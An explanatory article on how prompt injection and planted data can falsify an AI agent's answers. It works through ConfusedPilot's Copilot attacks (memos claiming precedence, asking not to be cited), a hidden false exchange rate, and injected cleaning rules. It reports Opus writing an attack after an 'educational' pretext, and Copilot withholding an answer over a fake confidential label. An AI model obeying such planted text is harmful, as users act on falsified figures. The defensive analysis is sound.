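# Prompt injection that falsifies an AI agent's results without stealing data

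## Prompt injection, sandboxes and the integrity of an answer

Prompt injection is an attack on software built on a large language model. An attacker plants text in material the model will read, and the model then does something its user did not ask for. The attack is usually indirect, meaning the attacker writes into a web page, email or spreadsheet that the model later reads, rather than addressing the model directly. Most public discussion concerns theft, where the planted text makes the model send private data to an outsider. But planted text can also make the model give its user a wrong answer, even if no data leaves the user's computer.

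The question matters most for AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as file access, code execution or search. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent keeps state from one step to the next and changes its surroundings as it works. A model that takes one input and returns one output does neither, so an attacker has less to exploit.

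### From a request to a figure

Suppose a finance manager uploads a file of quarterly orders and asks an agent for revenue by region. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, describe the loop that follows. The program around the model keeps a running text, called the context, which begins with the developer's instructions and a description of the available tools. The program appends the manager's request and sends the whole context to the model, which returns either a tool call or a final answer. If the model returns a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the context and sends everything back. This repeats until the model returns a final answer.

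For a sales report, the first call probably opens the file and prints the column names with a few rows. The model then writes and runs a short program that adds up the amounts for each region, and the totals come back into the context. If the output contains something odd, such as a blank region or an order that looks cancelled, the model may print the rows concerned and correct its program. Then it saves a workbook and a chart and writes a few sentences about the main figure. All of this happens in a sandbox, a closed computing environment where the agent reads files and runs code with limited or no network access.

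The summing program ignores a column of free text or treats it as plain data. Text planted in that spreadsheet column can affect the model only if some step, such as a file preview or a search for cancelled orders, prints it into the model's context.

In an invented example, a firm has 12,000 order lines for the third quarter, worth €400 each on average, so its revenue is €4.8 million. Each line has a region, an amount and a free-text note that the customer can fill in when ordering. One customer uses the note to tell any AI reading it to leave 900 orders from the East region out of the revenue figure. The agent prints the note while looking through the file and adds a filter to its program that excludes those orders, which are worth €360,000.

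| Region | True revenue (€ million) | Reported revenue (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| North | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| South | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| East | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| West | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Total | 4.80 | 4.44 |

The total is 7.5% too low, and the figure for East is 40% too low. The program ran without an error, and its arithmetic is correct for the rows that passed the filter.

### Why a customer's note can act as an instruction

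A clerk who read such a note would know that customers have no say in how the firm counts its revenue. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines indirect prompt injection on the same basis, as instructions in outside content that influence an agent although their source has no legitimate authority to direct it. The author of a web page may decide what the page contains, and a customer may write anything in a note field, but neither has the authority to redefine the user's task.

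The model has no dependable way to apply that distinction. The developer's instructions, the manager's request and the customer's note all reach it as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a hostile entry in a web form runs as a database command. He thinks security professionals often get the comparison wrong. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which fixes the command first and passes the form entry separately, so the database engine can never interpret the entry as a command. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, with no equivalent separation between instructions and data. In his example, a candidate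 hides a line in his CV asking a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve him. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a comparable fix, and he advises developers to reduce its likelihood and impact instead.

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", makes much the same argument in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He argues that models follow instructions in whatever content reaches them, whether or not the instructions came from the operator. He adds that they do so unpredictably, so the same note might work on one run and fail on the next.

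Newer models resist prompt injection much better than older ones. Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* describes two results from 2026. Fernando Irarrázaval challenged the public to email his assistant, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and extract a secret from it, and all 6,000 attempts failed. Anthropic commissioned an outside test of its coding agent, Claude Code, and reported that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three newer models running in the agent's "auto mode", in which a classifier vets the agent's actions. Willison would like more independent confirmation, and he still advises against systems where a successful injection could do irreversible damage. Irarrázaval's contest also scored only leaked secrets, so an email that made the assistant misstate a date or a sum would have counted as a failed attempt.

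### Confidentiality, integrity and four causes of a wrong figure

That scoring rule reflects an old distinction in computer security between confidentiality and integrity. One definition in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes confidentiality as the property that information does not become available to unauthorised people or processes. Exfiltration, or sending data out to someone who should not have it, breaks confidentiality. Integrity concerns the accuracy and completeness of information, and one NIST definition describes it as guarding against improper modification or destruction. In the sales example, the order file keeps its integrity because all 12,000 lines are still there, but the report made from it lacks integrity because someone without authority caused 900 of those lines to go uncounted.

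In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, NIST (2025) separates indirect prompt injection attacks on integrity from those that compromise privacy. In its examples of integrity attacks, the model produces arbitrarily incorrect summaries, gives answers the attacker chose or hides particular sources. NIST warns that the disruption can be too subtle for the user to notice, and that the user is often also the person harmed.

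Still, a total of €4.44 million does not prove that anyone attacked. At least four different causes could produce it:

1. The model obeys a planted instruction. The customer's note contains a command to leave out 900 orders, and the model treats the command as if the manager had given it. This is instruction injection.
2. The model takes a forged record for a trusted one. Here the note need not contain a command. It imitates the layout of something the agent relies on, for instance the result of an earlier step in which the finance system marked 900 East orders as cancelled. The model carries on with the manager's task, using the attacker's data. Choi and colleagues, who give a formal account of this data injection, found that most defences against planted instructions fail to stop it reliably.
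3. The model believes a plain false value. Someone with access to the order system enters wrong amounts, or a document in the folder overstates the goods returned from East. Nothing pretends to be something else, and a human analyst with the same material would probably get the same wrong total. A near relative in NIST's taxonomy is knowledge base poisoning, where an attacker alters the collection of documents a model searches so that certain questions get the attacker's answer.
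4. The model makes its own mistake. Perhaps its program drops the rows in which somebody typed the region in lower case. Nobody planted anything.

These categories can overlap. A customer's note claiming that 900 orders went back to the warehouse is a false statement in ordinary prose, but if the model accepts it as the firm's own returns data, the case starts to look like a forged record. In most cases, the category seems to depend on whether the model treated the text as a command, a record from a trusted source, or ordinary content that happened to be untrue. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Training a model to ignore stray commands does not protect it from a false price list or fix a badly written filter.

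### What closing the network achieves

Suppose the firm's IT department cuts the sandbox off from the network. This is worth doing because the agent can no longer post the order file to an outside address, whatever a note contains. It also blocks a two-stage attack in NIST's taxonomy, in which planted text sends the model to another page that holds further instructions. The security researcher Johann Rehberger similarly recommends running unattended coding agents in a container or virtual machine, restricting their outgoing traffic, monitoring them, and keeping passwords and keys out of the agents' reach. Willison passes on this advice with approval.

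The sales figure is as wrong as before. The note was already in the file when the manager uploaded it. The model reads the note, the program filters out the 900 orders, and the manager receives the €4.44 million figure in the agent's answer, the one channel that has to stay open for the agent to be useful. The attacker does not need a reply, because the aim was to give the manager that number.

The closed network does make this attack harder for an outsider. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack over several attempts, and an outsider who gets nothing back from the sandbox must find some other way to learn whether the note worked. A disgruntled employee who sees the finished report can learn this by reading it.

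### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Much of the practical advice on agents comes down to two rules of thumb, and it is worth checking the sales agent against both.

Willison published the first in June 2025 and called it the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent combines all three, an attacker can easily trick it into fetching private data and sending it out. If any one is missing, the theft fails. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which this sort of theft had worked, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot, and notes that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route for sending data out. Planted text can still reach the model after a fix of that kind, but it can no longer use that route to steal data.

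The sales agent has private data in the order file and untrusted content in the customer notes. With the network closed, it cannot communicate externally, so it passes the trifecta test. That result is correct for data theft, but a false figure requires only untrusted content and a user who relies on the answer. Private data is not necessary, since an agent that adds up published statistics could mislead its user just as well. Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* that the trifecta "only covers the risk of data exfiltration", and he considers some of the risks it leaves out to be nastier.

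He was welcoming a broader rule, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which appeared at the end of October that year. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, Meta proposes, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

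An agent that needs all three should not run on its own. It needs a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". The phrase "change state" extends the rule beyond theft to agents that delete files or place orders.

Meta does not specify whether saving a workbook inside the sandbox counts as changing state. If it does not, the sales agent has only A and B, and the rule allows it to work unsupervised. Meta's example of an AB design is an email assistant that may write freely only to trusted recipients and needs a person's approval for any other message. The finance manager is surely a trusted recipient, so the restriction that keeps private data in would let the false total through. If saving the workbook does count, the agent has all three properties and a person must approve or validate its work, which helps only if that person has something to compare €4.44 million with.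 Only the BC design, which keeps untrustworthy input away from the model, would have protected the figure against an outside customer, and here it would mean hiding the notes column.

Meta explicitly acknowledges this limit, cautioning that satisfying the rule is not sufficient against "lower consequence outcomes" of prompt injection, such as misinformation in the agent's response. It lists agents' mistakes and hallucinations separately, as threats that do not come from injection. Whether a wrong revenue figure always has lower consequences than a leaked one is debatable.

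Willison also had second thoughts. On Hacker News, as simonw (2025), he objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state as "safe", although that combination can do harm without access to private data. The same objection seems to apply to the combination of A and B whenever a person acts on what the agent reports.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI sells a product with roughly the restriction that the firm's IT department had in mind. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) presented the setting in February, at first for organisations on enterprise, education and healthcare plans. Personal accounts began to get it in June. Lockdown Mode is optional, and OpenAI aims it at people who face unusual risks or handle sensitive material, such as executives and security teams.

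According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, the setting limits ChatGPT's browsing to cached copies of web pages. ChatGPT no longer fetches images from the web and may not display images in its regular responses. Deep research and agent mode, the two features in which ChatGPT works through long tasks on its own, are off. Users cannot give code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, access to the network, and ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse. These limits are deterministic: ordinary software enforces them, so no model has to judge whether a request looks suspicious. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, praises the setting for this because it removes the exfiltration leg of the trifecta in a way that injected text cannot override. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings offer no robust protection against a determined attempt at exfiltration.

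With the setting on, users can still upload files and ChatGPT can still analyse them. In organisation-managed workspaces, the setting does not automatically switch off every connected app, so administrators have to choose which ones to allow. It also does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so anyone who analyses files with Codex has to restrict network access in Codex's own settings.

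OpenAI says that Lockdown Mode does not keep injections out of the content ChatGPT processes, and that a malicious instruction hidden in an uploaded file could still "cause an incorrect answer". The setting may reduce the number of hostile files that arrive, since ChatGPT can no longer download them, but it does not affect files the user uploads. If the finance manager turned Lockdown Mode on and uploaded the order file, ChatGPT would still receive the customer's note.

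### The routes that remain open

The most direct route for an attack is the answer itself. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of agents that use the web, notes that planted content can "suppress or falsify information" as well as expose it. In the sales report, the planted content suppresses 900 orders and falsifies the total for East.

Saved files spread further than the agent's answer. The workbook with €0.54 million in the East row may end up in a board presentation or next year's comparison, long after people have forgotten which agent produced it. A saved file can also carry the attack itself. Willison describes a demonstration by Håkon Måløy against Copilot for Word, Microsoft's writing assistant. Måløy hid instructions in a document that Copilot later used as source material. Copilot could then alter the document the user was drafting and copy the hidden instructions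 into it, so the new document carried the attack too. Microsoft had 144 days to work on the problem before Måløy published, but no mitigation yet covered the whole class of attack. The copied instructions need no network connection of their own to spread, because people share documents at work.

The manager who reads the report has everything the sandbox withheld from the agent, including email, a budget and the authority to commit the firm. David C recommends that a model's privileges drop to the level of whichever party supplied the information it is processing, a principle that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Applied strictly, the principle would mean trusting the agent's total no more than the word of the customer who typed the note. In practice, the manager sees a finished workbook from a company tool and may freeze hiring in the East region because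 of it. The firm's security systems would not block that decision, because the manager is entitled to make it.

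## How injected text changes the figure an agent reports

In the sales example, the customer's note made the agent leave out 900 orders. Planted text can also falsify a figure when the agent counts every row. If two documents in a folder conflict, the text can make the model rely on the false one and not mention the true one. It can make the model drop the source reference that would let a reader check the answer. It can also supply a number that the calculation needs and that appears nowhere else in the files, such as an exchange rate. The original documents don't change, so a colleague who opens them later will find the true figures and may not see why the report differed.

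### ConfusedPilot

In 2024, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated several of these techniques in *ConfusedPilot*, a set of attacks on Copilot for Microsoft 365. Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's own documents, using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system splits the documents into blocks in advance and stores a numerical representation of each block in a database. When an employee asks a question, the system finds the blocks whose representations best match the question and adds their text to the prompt. The model answers from this longer prompt, and the answer goes through a compliance check before the employee sees it.

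The name plays on an old security problem, the "confused deputy", in which someone with few privileges tricks a more privileged program into misusing its privileges. The attacker in the paper is an ordinary employee who can save a document to a shared drive. She cannot alter Copilot's model, edit her colleagues' files or change their questions, but Copilot will fetch her document and pass it to the model.

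The team's example involves a fictional firm, WeSellThneeds LLC, which sells fleece jackets in a region called Whoville. Alice, the regional sales manager, writes a memo on the fourth quarter. Bob, the executive sales director, asks Copilot about jacket sales and decides where the firm should expand. Eve, a saleswoman in Alice's division, wants to undermine the Whoville business and saves another memo.

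| | Alice's true memo | Eve's false memo |
|---|---|---|
| North Whoville | $11.1 million, up 65% | $1.1 million, down 65% |
| West Whoville | $14.1 million, up 25% | $4.1 million, down 25% |
| South Whoville | $25.3 million, up 35% | $5.3 million, down 35% |
| Conclusion | Expand into East Whoville | Shut down sales in Whoville |

Alice's three regional figures add up to $50.5 million and Eve's add up to $10.5 million. If Bob relied on Eve's memo, he would understate the revenue by 79%.

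### Why the false memo failed on its own

The first version of Eve's memo contained only false figures and a false conclusion. When Bob asked about jacket sales, Copilot reported from Eve's memo that the firm planned to leave Whoville, then from the other memo that it planned to expand there. It named the author of each memo and linked to both. RoyChowdhury and colleagues count this as a failed attack because they expect that Bob would become suspicious and people would start questioning Eve's memo.

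Eve then added a sentence to the same memo, claiming that the memo took precedence over all other documents and that no other document should be used as a source. Copilot now answered from Eve's memo alone and never mentioned Alice's. Retrieval had worked normally. According to the paper, the prompt still contained material from both memos, so the model received the true figures but left them out of its answer. A log of retrieved documents would therefore have listed Alice's memo, and an auditor could have wrongly concluded that Copilot had used it.

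Eve's figures, the drive and Bob's question stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the added sentence fairly well. The sentence worked whether it was at the beginning, middle or end of the memo. The team also lists other wordings for the same purpose, such as a claim that the memo holds the only correct data, or that it is the most recent version and everything else is out of date.

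A claim to be the most recent version is hard to defend against because honest people often make the same claim. A finance department that reissues its figures will say that they replace last week's, and an assistant that ignored this would give wrong answers. Eve has no authority to overrule her manager's memo, but an assistant can't tell that from her wording. RoyChowdhury and colleagues raise a related objection to making models ignore every instruction in retrieved documents. If a user asks Copilot to summarise a report by following the company's tutorial on summarising reports, Copilot has to follow the tutorial's instructions.

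The answers printed in the paper combine Alice's dollar amounts with Eve's percentage falls, so North Whoville appears as $11.1 million, down 65%. Taken literally, the answers show that Copilot changed the trend and the recommendation but kept the true revenue. The paper does not comment on this. The same mixture appears in the printed answer to the failed attack and in each false answer after it, so a copying error in the write-up seems likelier than a real blend of the two memos. Either way, the example is better evidence that one sentence can make Copilot ignore a document than that Copilot reproduced Eve's exact figures.

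### Removing the citation and deleting the memo

Copilot's answer still linked to Eve's memo, so Bob could have opened it and become suspicious that a junior saleswoman was announcing the closure of a region. Eve's next version therefore also asked Copilot not to cite the document, giving privacy as the reason. Copilot repeated the false account without a link. Bob could now either accept a figure he couldn't trace or reject every answer without a citation, which would mean losing some correct ones. The paper also warns that readers may assume an unsourced answer is something Copilot knows independently, and trust it too much.

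In a variant, Eve labelled her memo confidential. Copilot then refused to answer Bob's question, even though Alice's memo had no such label. Bob would have to search the drive himself to find the true figure.

Another attack used the delay between a change on the drive and the next update of Copilot's index. Eve saved a false memo, waited for Copilot to index it and then deleted it. For a while, Copilot kept answering from the indexed copy. The answer printed in the paper credits the false findings to Alice and includes a link that no longer opens. The authors say that Bob could not identify the attacker from a dead link. This may be overstated, since the link's label still gives Eve's name, but Bob could no longer read the memo to see what was wrong with it.

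The effect was brief. After Eve deleted the file, Copilot kept using its contents for an average of 42 seconds, or 74 seconds if she removed the text but left the file in place. It could also write a new document from removed text for about 39 seconds, but not once the whole file was gone. For the attack to work after she removed the material, Bob would have to ask his question within about a minute. Accounts for a wider audience make the persistence sound more serious. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *New ConfusedPilot Attack Targets AI Systems with Data Poisoning* that corrupted information might linger after removal. Mandy (2024), in *ConfusedPilot*, an article for Symmetry Systems, warned of "a series of poor decisions over time". The company's chief executive, Mohit Tiwari, supervised the research.

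A saved copy lasts much longer. Suppose Bob pastes Copilot's answer into a planning document and shares it. Copilot can index that document and use it to answer the next colleague who asks, even after Eve has removed her memo. An auditor would then find the false figures in a file that Bob wrote in good faith. The team says its experiments confirmed that such chains are possible, and mentions running the deletion attack after the attack that suppressed Alice's memo.

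### What the evaluation measured

For the evaluation, the team generated a larger set of documents from HotpotQA, a public collection of questions and answers, and stored them in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. They added malicious documents, asked Copilot the same question repeatedly, and recorded how long the answer took to change. The table gives the delays in seconds for the smallest setting and the two largest.

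| Attack | 100 genuine, 1 malicious | 500 genuine, 5 malicious | 500 genuine, 50 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress other documents | 74 | 336 | 406 |
| Remove the citation | 213 | 623 | 687 |
| Remove the citation, with suppression already working | 38 | 87 | 107 |
| Block the answer | 284 | 672 | 712 |
| Block the answer, with suppression already working | 57 | 104 | 138 |

The delay grew with the number of documents, which the paper attributes to the time Copilot needs to process them. It also grew when the attacker could open fewer of the genuine documents. With access to only half of the 500, and five malicious documents in the set, the attacker waited 587 seconds for suppression to work instead of 336. The longest delay in the tests was under twelve minutes, which would not hinder an insider much.

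The paper reports how soon an attack took effect but gives no attack success rate, the share of test runs in which planted text achieves the attacker's aim. It is therefore unclear whether Eve's sentence would mislead Bob nearly every time or only occasionally. The result still matters because the team attacked a commercial product with its protections running, and the attacker needed only an employee's ordinary access.

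### Microsoft's response and newer models

Mandy says Microsoft took the lead in contacting the researchers after they presented the work at DEF CON, a hacker conference, but he does not mention a fix. On its *ConfusedPilot* project page, SPARK Lab says the problem is not unique to Copilot, since it also occurred in RAG systems that used OpenAI's models and two openly available ones, LLaMA and Vicuna. The lab mainly blames companies that set up access control and data security badly.

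Better access control would reduce the number of people who could do what Eve did, but it probably would not have stopped Eve, because a saleswoman has good reason to save sales memos where her manager and director can read them. SPARK Lab also concedes that a perfect hierarchy of permissions is very difficult to build.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports results from the security firm Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect prompt injection. A single attempt against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rate within 15 attempts was 5.9%. Some other current models did much worse, with 15-attempt rates of 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and 43.9% for the related Luna model.

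Anthropic also reported that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* points out that this result required extra software that scans incoming content for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions. Without that software, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5.

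Nobody ran these tests on Copilot with Eve's memo, so they do not show whether her sentence would work today. A model like Opus 5 would probably recognise a blunt command to ignore all other documents, but it might have more trouble with a polite note saying that the attached figures supersede an earlier draft. Håkon Måløy's attack on Copilot for Word is another reason not to assume that Microsoft's products are now safe from this kind of manipulation.

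### A planted exchange rate

Eve had to suppress Alice's memo because it contradicted hers. An attacker doesn't have to suppress anything if nothing else in the files contradicts the number they supply. ShiftMag's *AI agents aren’t safe from prompt injection, and spreadsheets prove it* (2026) shows this with an ordinary office task.

The author, a software developer, made up offers from three cloud hosting companies, Krendola Cloud, Nimbrastack and Thessvane Systems. Each offer was an Excel file listing prices for web hosting, storage and computing under several billing plans. Thessvane was the cheapest and Krendola the most expensive. The author asked an agent to read the files and choose the offer that would cost least in the long term, giving equal weight to the three services. The agent was Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop product, running Sonnet 5 on a low reasoning setting to save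 money. It had to answer in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read, and give the winner's name and each company's prices. When the files contained no injected text, the agent correctly chose Thessvane.

The author then played the part of Krendola and asked Opus to write an attack. Opus refused at first, then agreed when told that the file was for an educational article. Opus invented an official-sounding pricing directive that made Krendola look cheaper, repeated the claim seven times, hid references to it around the workbook and imitated messages from the program that runs the agent.

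Sonnet chose Thessvane again. Before its JSON answer, it warned that the Krendola file contained hidden text meant to make it inflate the rivals' prices and conceal this from the user. It also noted that the real price tables contradicted the hidden claims.

The next attempt contained no commands. The author converted Krendola's prices from euros into dollars at the correct rate, so every visible price was accurate, and left the other two offers in euros. The agent now needed an exchange rate to compare the offers. The author put a false one in a cell that someone opening the file would not notice, valuing a dollar at €0.68 when the actual rate was €0.86. Sonnet used the false rate and picked Krendola as the cheapest. Opus 5, on its highest reasoning setting, made the same choice.

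### What the false rate does to the comparison

If Krendola charges *p* dollars, the true price in euros is 0.86 × *p*, but the agent calculates 0.68 × *p*. Since 0.68 ÷ 0.86 is about 0.79, every dollar price looks about 21% lower than it is. The article also gives the true rate as 1.15 dollars to the euro, or just under €0.87 per dollar, which would make the error nearly 22%.

The same ratio shows how large a gap the attack can close. Turned upside down, 0.86 divided by 0.68 is 1.26, so Krendola wins as long as its true price is less than about 26% above that of the cheapest rival. With invented monthly prices, the comparison could look like this:

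| Offer | True price | Price in the file | Price the agent compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thessvane Systems | €100.00 | €100.00 | €100.00 |
| Nimbrastack | €110.00 | €110.00 | €110.00 |
| Krendola Cloud | €120.00 | $139.53 | €94.88 |

A buyer who accepts the agent's choice pays €20 a month more than necessary. If Krendola's true price had been €130, the agent would have calculated about €103 and chosen Thessvane despite the false rate. An attacker with a worse offer would need a more extreme exchange rate, which a reader is more likely to notice. The false rate here swaps two digits of the real one, and the author says Krendola could pass it off as a typing error.

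Listing the prices in the answer was meant to let the user check the agent's work. In the honest run, the user could see that Thessvane's prices were lowest. After the false conversion, the listed prices support the wrong winner. The user can confirm that the agent compared the numbers correctly, but the error occurred before the comparison.

### Why the models accepted it

Exchange rates change every day, so a model cannot know the current one from its training and has to look it up or find it in the material it has been given. The author observes that looking it up takes an extra tool call, whereas the planted rate was already in the file. The rate also didn't look out of place there, because a supplier that quotes in dollars might well state a conversion rate for its European customers.

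A sandbox without a network connection may make this attack easier, because the agent cannot look up the rate online and the planted value may be the only current figure it has. The firm could avoid this by placing an approved table of rates in the sandbox, but an IT department that closed the network to stop data theft may not have thought of it.

Nothing in the ShiftMag files contradicted the false rate. In Whoville, Alice's memo contradicted Eve's, and Copilot showed both until Eve added an instruction. Sonnet also cited the genuine price tables when it rejected Opus's elaborate attack. The three cases suggest that a false value is most dangerous when nothing else the agent reads contradicts it. According to the ShiftMag article, an agent in a new session is also less likely to have the correct rate in its context, although an older session would have it only by luck.

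In the author's view, several common practices helped the attacker. Smaller models and low reasoning settings save money but make the agent easier to deceive. A short prompt that does not mention exchange rates lets the supplier define them. The author suspects that, apart from the choice of model, the strict JSON format mattered most because it had no field for the exchange rate. The agent could have mentioned the rate only by breaking the instruction to output nothing but the JSON.

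Opus usually added a note after the JSON saying which rate it had used, though it still named Krendola as the winner. Sonnet mostly kept to the format and did not mention the rate. A buyer who reads the note can catch the error, but only if they know that 0.68 is wrong. If another program reads the answer, it may discard anything outside the expected fields, including the note, before a person sees it.

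It is hard to judge how much the required format contributed to the lack of a warning from Sonnet. Sonnet had broken the same format to warn about the cruder attack, so the instruction did not prevent every warning. It may not have identified anything about the conversion rate that needed a warning. Running the same false file with a free-form answer would help separate the two explanations, but the article does not report such a run.

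The author then asked a model to check the files for planted text before the comparison. After further changes to the Krendola file, the attack got past this check too.

The demonstration is one author's test on one small task with invented companies. The article says that the injection "consistently" worked on Sonnet and that Opus "usually" added its note, but it does not give the number of runs. The author has published the files in a companion repository, along with a small evaluation suite covering Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Terra and Sol, so others can repeat the test. For now, the demonstration is good evidence that two current models can accept a planted rate, but weak evidence of how often they would do so in a real purchasing department.

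The same approach should work with other values that an agent needs but cannot know. The author mentions dates, the weather and share prices. In business files, a tax rate or a discount agreed last month could be used the same way. Spreadsheet assistants may be especially exposed. PromptArmor's *ai in excel and google sheets prompt injection and data exfiltration risks* describes products such as Claude for Excel that build entire financial models, and such a model can depend on dozens of such assumptions.

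The sales report would also be vulnerable if the West region invoiced in dollars. The false exchange rate would reduce the region's reported sales from €1.20 million to €0.95 million and the firm's total from €4.80 million to €4.55 million, even though the agent had counted all 12,000 orders.

### Whether a believed false value counts as prompt injection

Sonnet carried out the user's request as written, but it used the planted exchange rate, which was false and contained no instructions. In August, after Willison (2026) wrote about one of Johann Rehberger's attacks on Claude Code, a reader objected that it was not classic prompt injection because the model had never followed a malicious instruction from the website involved. Willison agreed and now calls it a "confused environment attack", meaning that the agent's surroundings produce the exploit. By that standard, the false exchange rate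 is not classic prompt injection either.

ShiftMag's author calls this case prompt injection, and the label has some merit. Ordinary bad data misleads anyone who reads it, but this value was where only software would find it. The author chose it because a model cannot supply it from memory. The supplier in the story wanted the agent to recommend the wrong offer, and the agent did. If the cell had imitated the output of a currency service, the case would start to overlap with the forged records that Choi and colleagues study.

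Sources also disagree about whether to call ConfusedPilot poisoning. RoyChowdhury and colleagues distinguish their attack from poisoning, which they define as tampering with the data used to train a model. But SPARK Lab says the attack depends on an insider who has poisoned the firm's data, and Infosecurity Magazine put "data poisoning" in its headline.

Defenders will probably find it more useful to ask who had the authority to set the number. A supplier may state its own prices but not set the exchange rate, and Eve may write a memo but not decide that it outranks her manager's. Defenders can catch both attacks this way, whether or not the text contains a command.

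The label still affects which defence a firm buys. Eve's memo contains planted instructions that a detector can look for. In the Krendola file, the detector would have to flag a conversion rate, and one that flagged every conversion rate would also flag honest suppliers. The firm may also rely too much on benchmarks. Sonnet 5's rate on the Gray Swan test is for injection attacks in general and does not predict how often Sonnet will use a false exchange rate.

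People who treat the planted rate as bad data check it differently. They compare it with an official source and correct it, which works regardless of who entered it or why. But people who clean data mostly expect accidents. They see 0.68 where 0.86 should be, fix what looks like a typing error, and don't think to check the other files that Krendola has sent.

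## How injected text changes records, files and code in the sandbox

The false exchange rate changed one number in one comparison. An agent that prepares a sales report has more opportunities to go wrong, because it also removes rows, writes code and saves files that other people will use. Injected text read near the start can affect every later step. Agents that haven't been attacked make similar changes at each step, so a harmful change may not stand out.

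### The sales report, step by step

| Step | What injected text could change | What would still look normal |
|---|---|---|
| Load the data | Which file, sheet or version the agent opens | The file opens and the columns have the expected names |
| Clean it | Which orders count as duplicates, tests or cancellations | Cleaning nearly always removes some rows |
| Write the script | The definition of revenue, a filter or a conversion rate | The code is valid and has a sensible comment |
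| Run it | What the model takes the output to be | There is no error message |
| Save the table and chart | An amount, a formula, a region's label or a link | The workbook opens and the chart matches the table |
| Report | Which exclusions and doubts the agent mentions | The summary agrees with the workbook |

Datasets often come with a README, a text file that explains what the columns mean. An agent has good reason to read it first, so it is a good place for an attacker to plant instructions. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), an article about handing research over to AI agents, warns that planted text in a README could make an agent silently exclude inconvenient rows. The article presents this as a risk and gives no measurements.

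Cleaning data involves more judgement than loading it. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested misleading text on six data-analysis agents. Text that presented capping large values at a threshold as a legitimate statistical choice worked with all four language models the team tried in one of the agents. Analysts do cap extreme values to estimate the size of a typical order, but a cap makes a revenue total wrong. If 60 of the firm's 12,000 orders were worth €10,000 each and the agent capped them at €2,000, revenue would fall by €480,000, or 10%.

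Extra rows can inflate a total. *TrustDABench* (2026), a benchmark for data analysis by language models, includes a test that appends summary, sample or check rows to a table, which change the answer if the model counts them. If the order file ended with a subtotal for East and the agent added it to the orders, East's revenue would double to €1.8 million. This can happen without an attacker, because many exported spreadsheets end with a subtotal.

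A wrong label is harder to catch because the amounts themselves don't change. If the agent swapped the South and East labels when it saved the chart, East would appear to have sold €1.5 million instead of €0.9 million, but the firm's total would still be €4.8 million.

### Why the script gives the same false total every time

Suppose the 900 excluded orders are the East region's orders for September, and the agent has accepted the customer's claim that they don't count. Its script might contain these lines:

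```python
orders = pd.read_csv("q3_orders.csv")
cancelled = (orders["region"] == "East") & (orders["date"] >= "2026-09-01")
totals = orders[~cancelled].groupby("region")["amount"].sum()
```

The second line marks the September orders from East. The third leaves them out and adds up the rest by region. The script reads 12,000 rows, keeps 11,100 and arrives at €4.44 million without raising an error. It will give the same result every time, on any computer.

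Several ordinary checks also pass. The four regional figures add up to the total, no amount is blank or negative, and the chart matches the table. A colleague who reads the code will see the filter, but a careful analyst might have written the same line if East really had cancelled its September orders, and the code does not record why the agent thought they were cancelled.

Rerunning the whole agent is a better test than rerunning only its script, because the model may ignore the note the second time. A second total of €4.80 million would at least show that something was wrong. Matching totals would be weaker evidence, because both runs read the same file.

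Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, left the source tables intact but altered the results that tools returned to the agent, for instance by attaching a correct revenue figure to the wrong store. They tested an OpenAI model in three agent frameworks on 118 tasks. Depending on the framework, it answered 92% to 99% of the tasks correctly with unaltered results and 59% to 67% with altered ones. Tao and Yin distinguish this from prompt injection because the altered results contained no instructions. The agent still faced a similar difficulty, since the wrong output looked normal.

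When only the first result was altered, a second attempt usually produced the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, answered 89% of the tasks correctly with one attempt and all of them with two. In a separate experiment on public tables, a fresh attempt succeeded in all 48 runs with clean data and failed in all 48 when the relevant values were still wrong.

The customer's note stays in the order file, so the sales agent will read it again whenever it rechecks its work. But the true amounts are also in the file, which gives the agent one advantage over those that failed. Most of Tao and Yin's tables had a dozen rows or fewer, so their exact rates may not apply to a file with 12,000 rows.

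### Forged records

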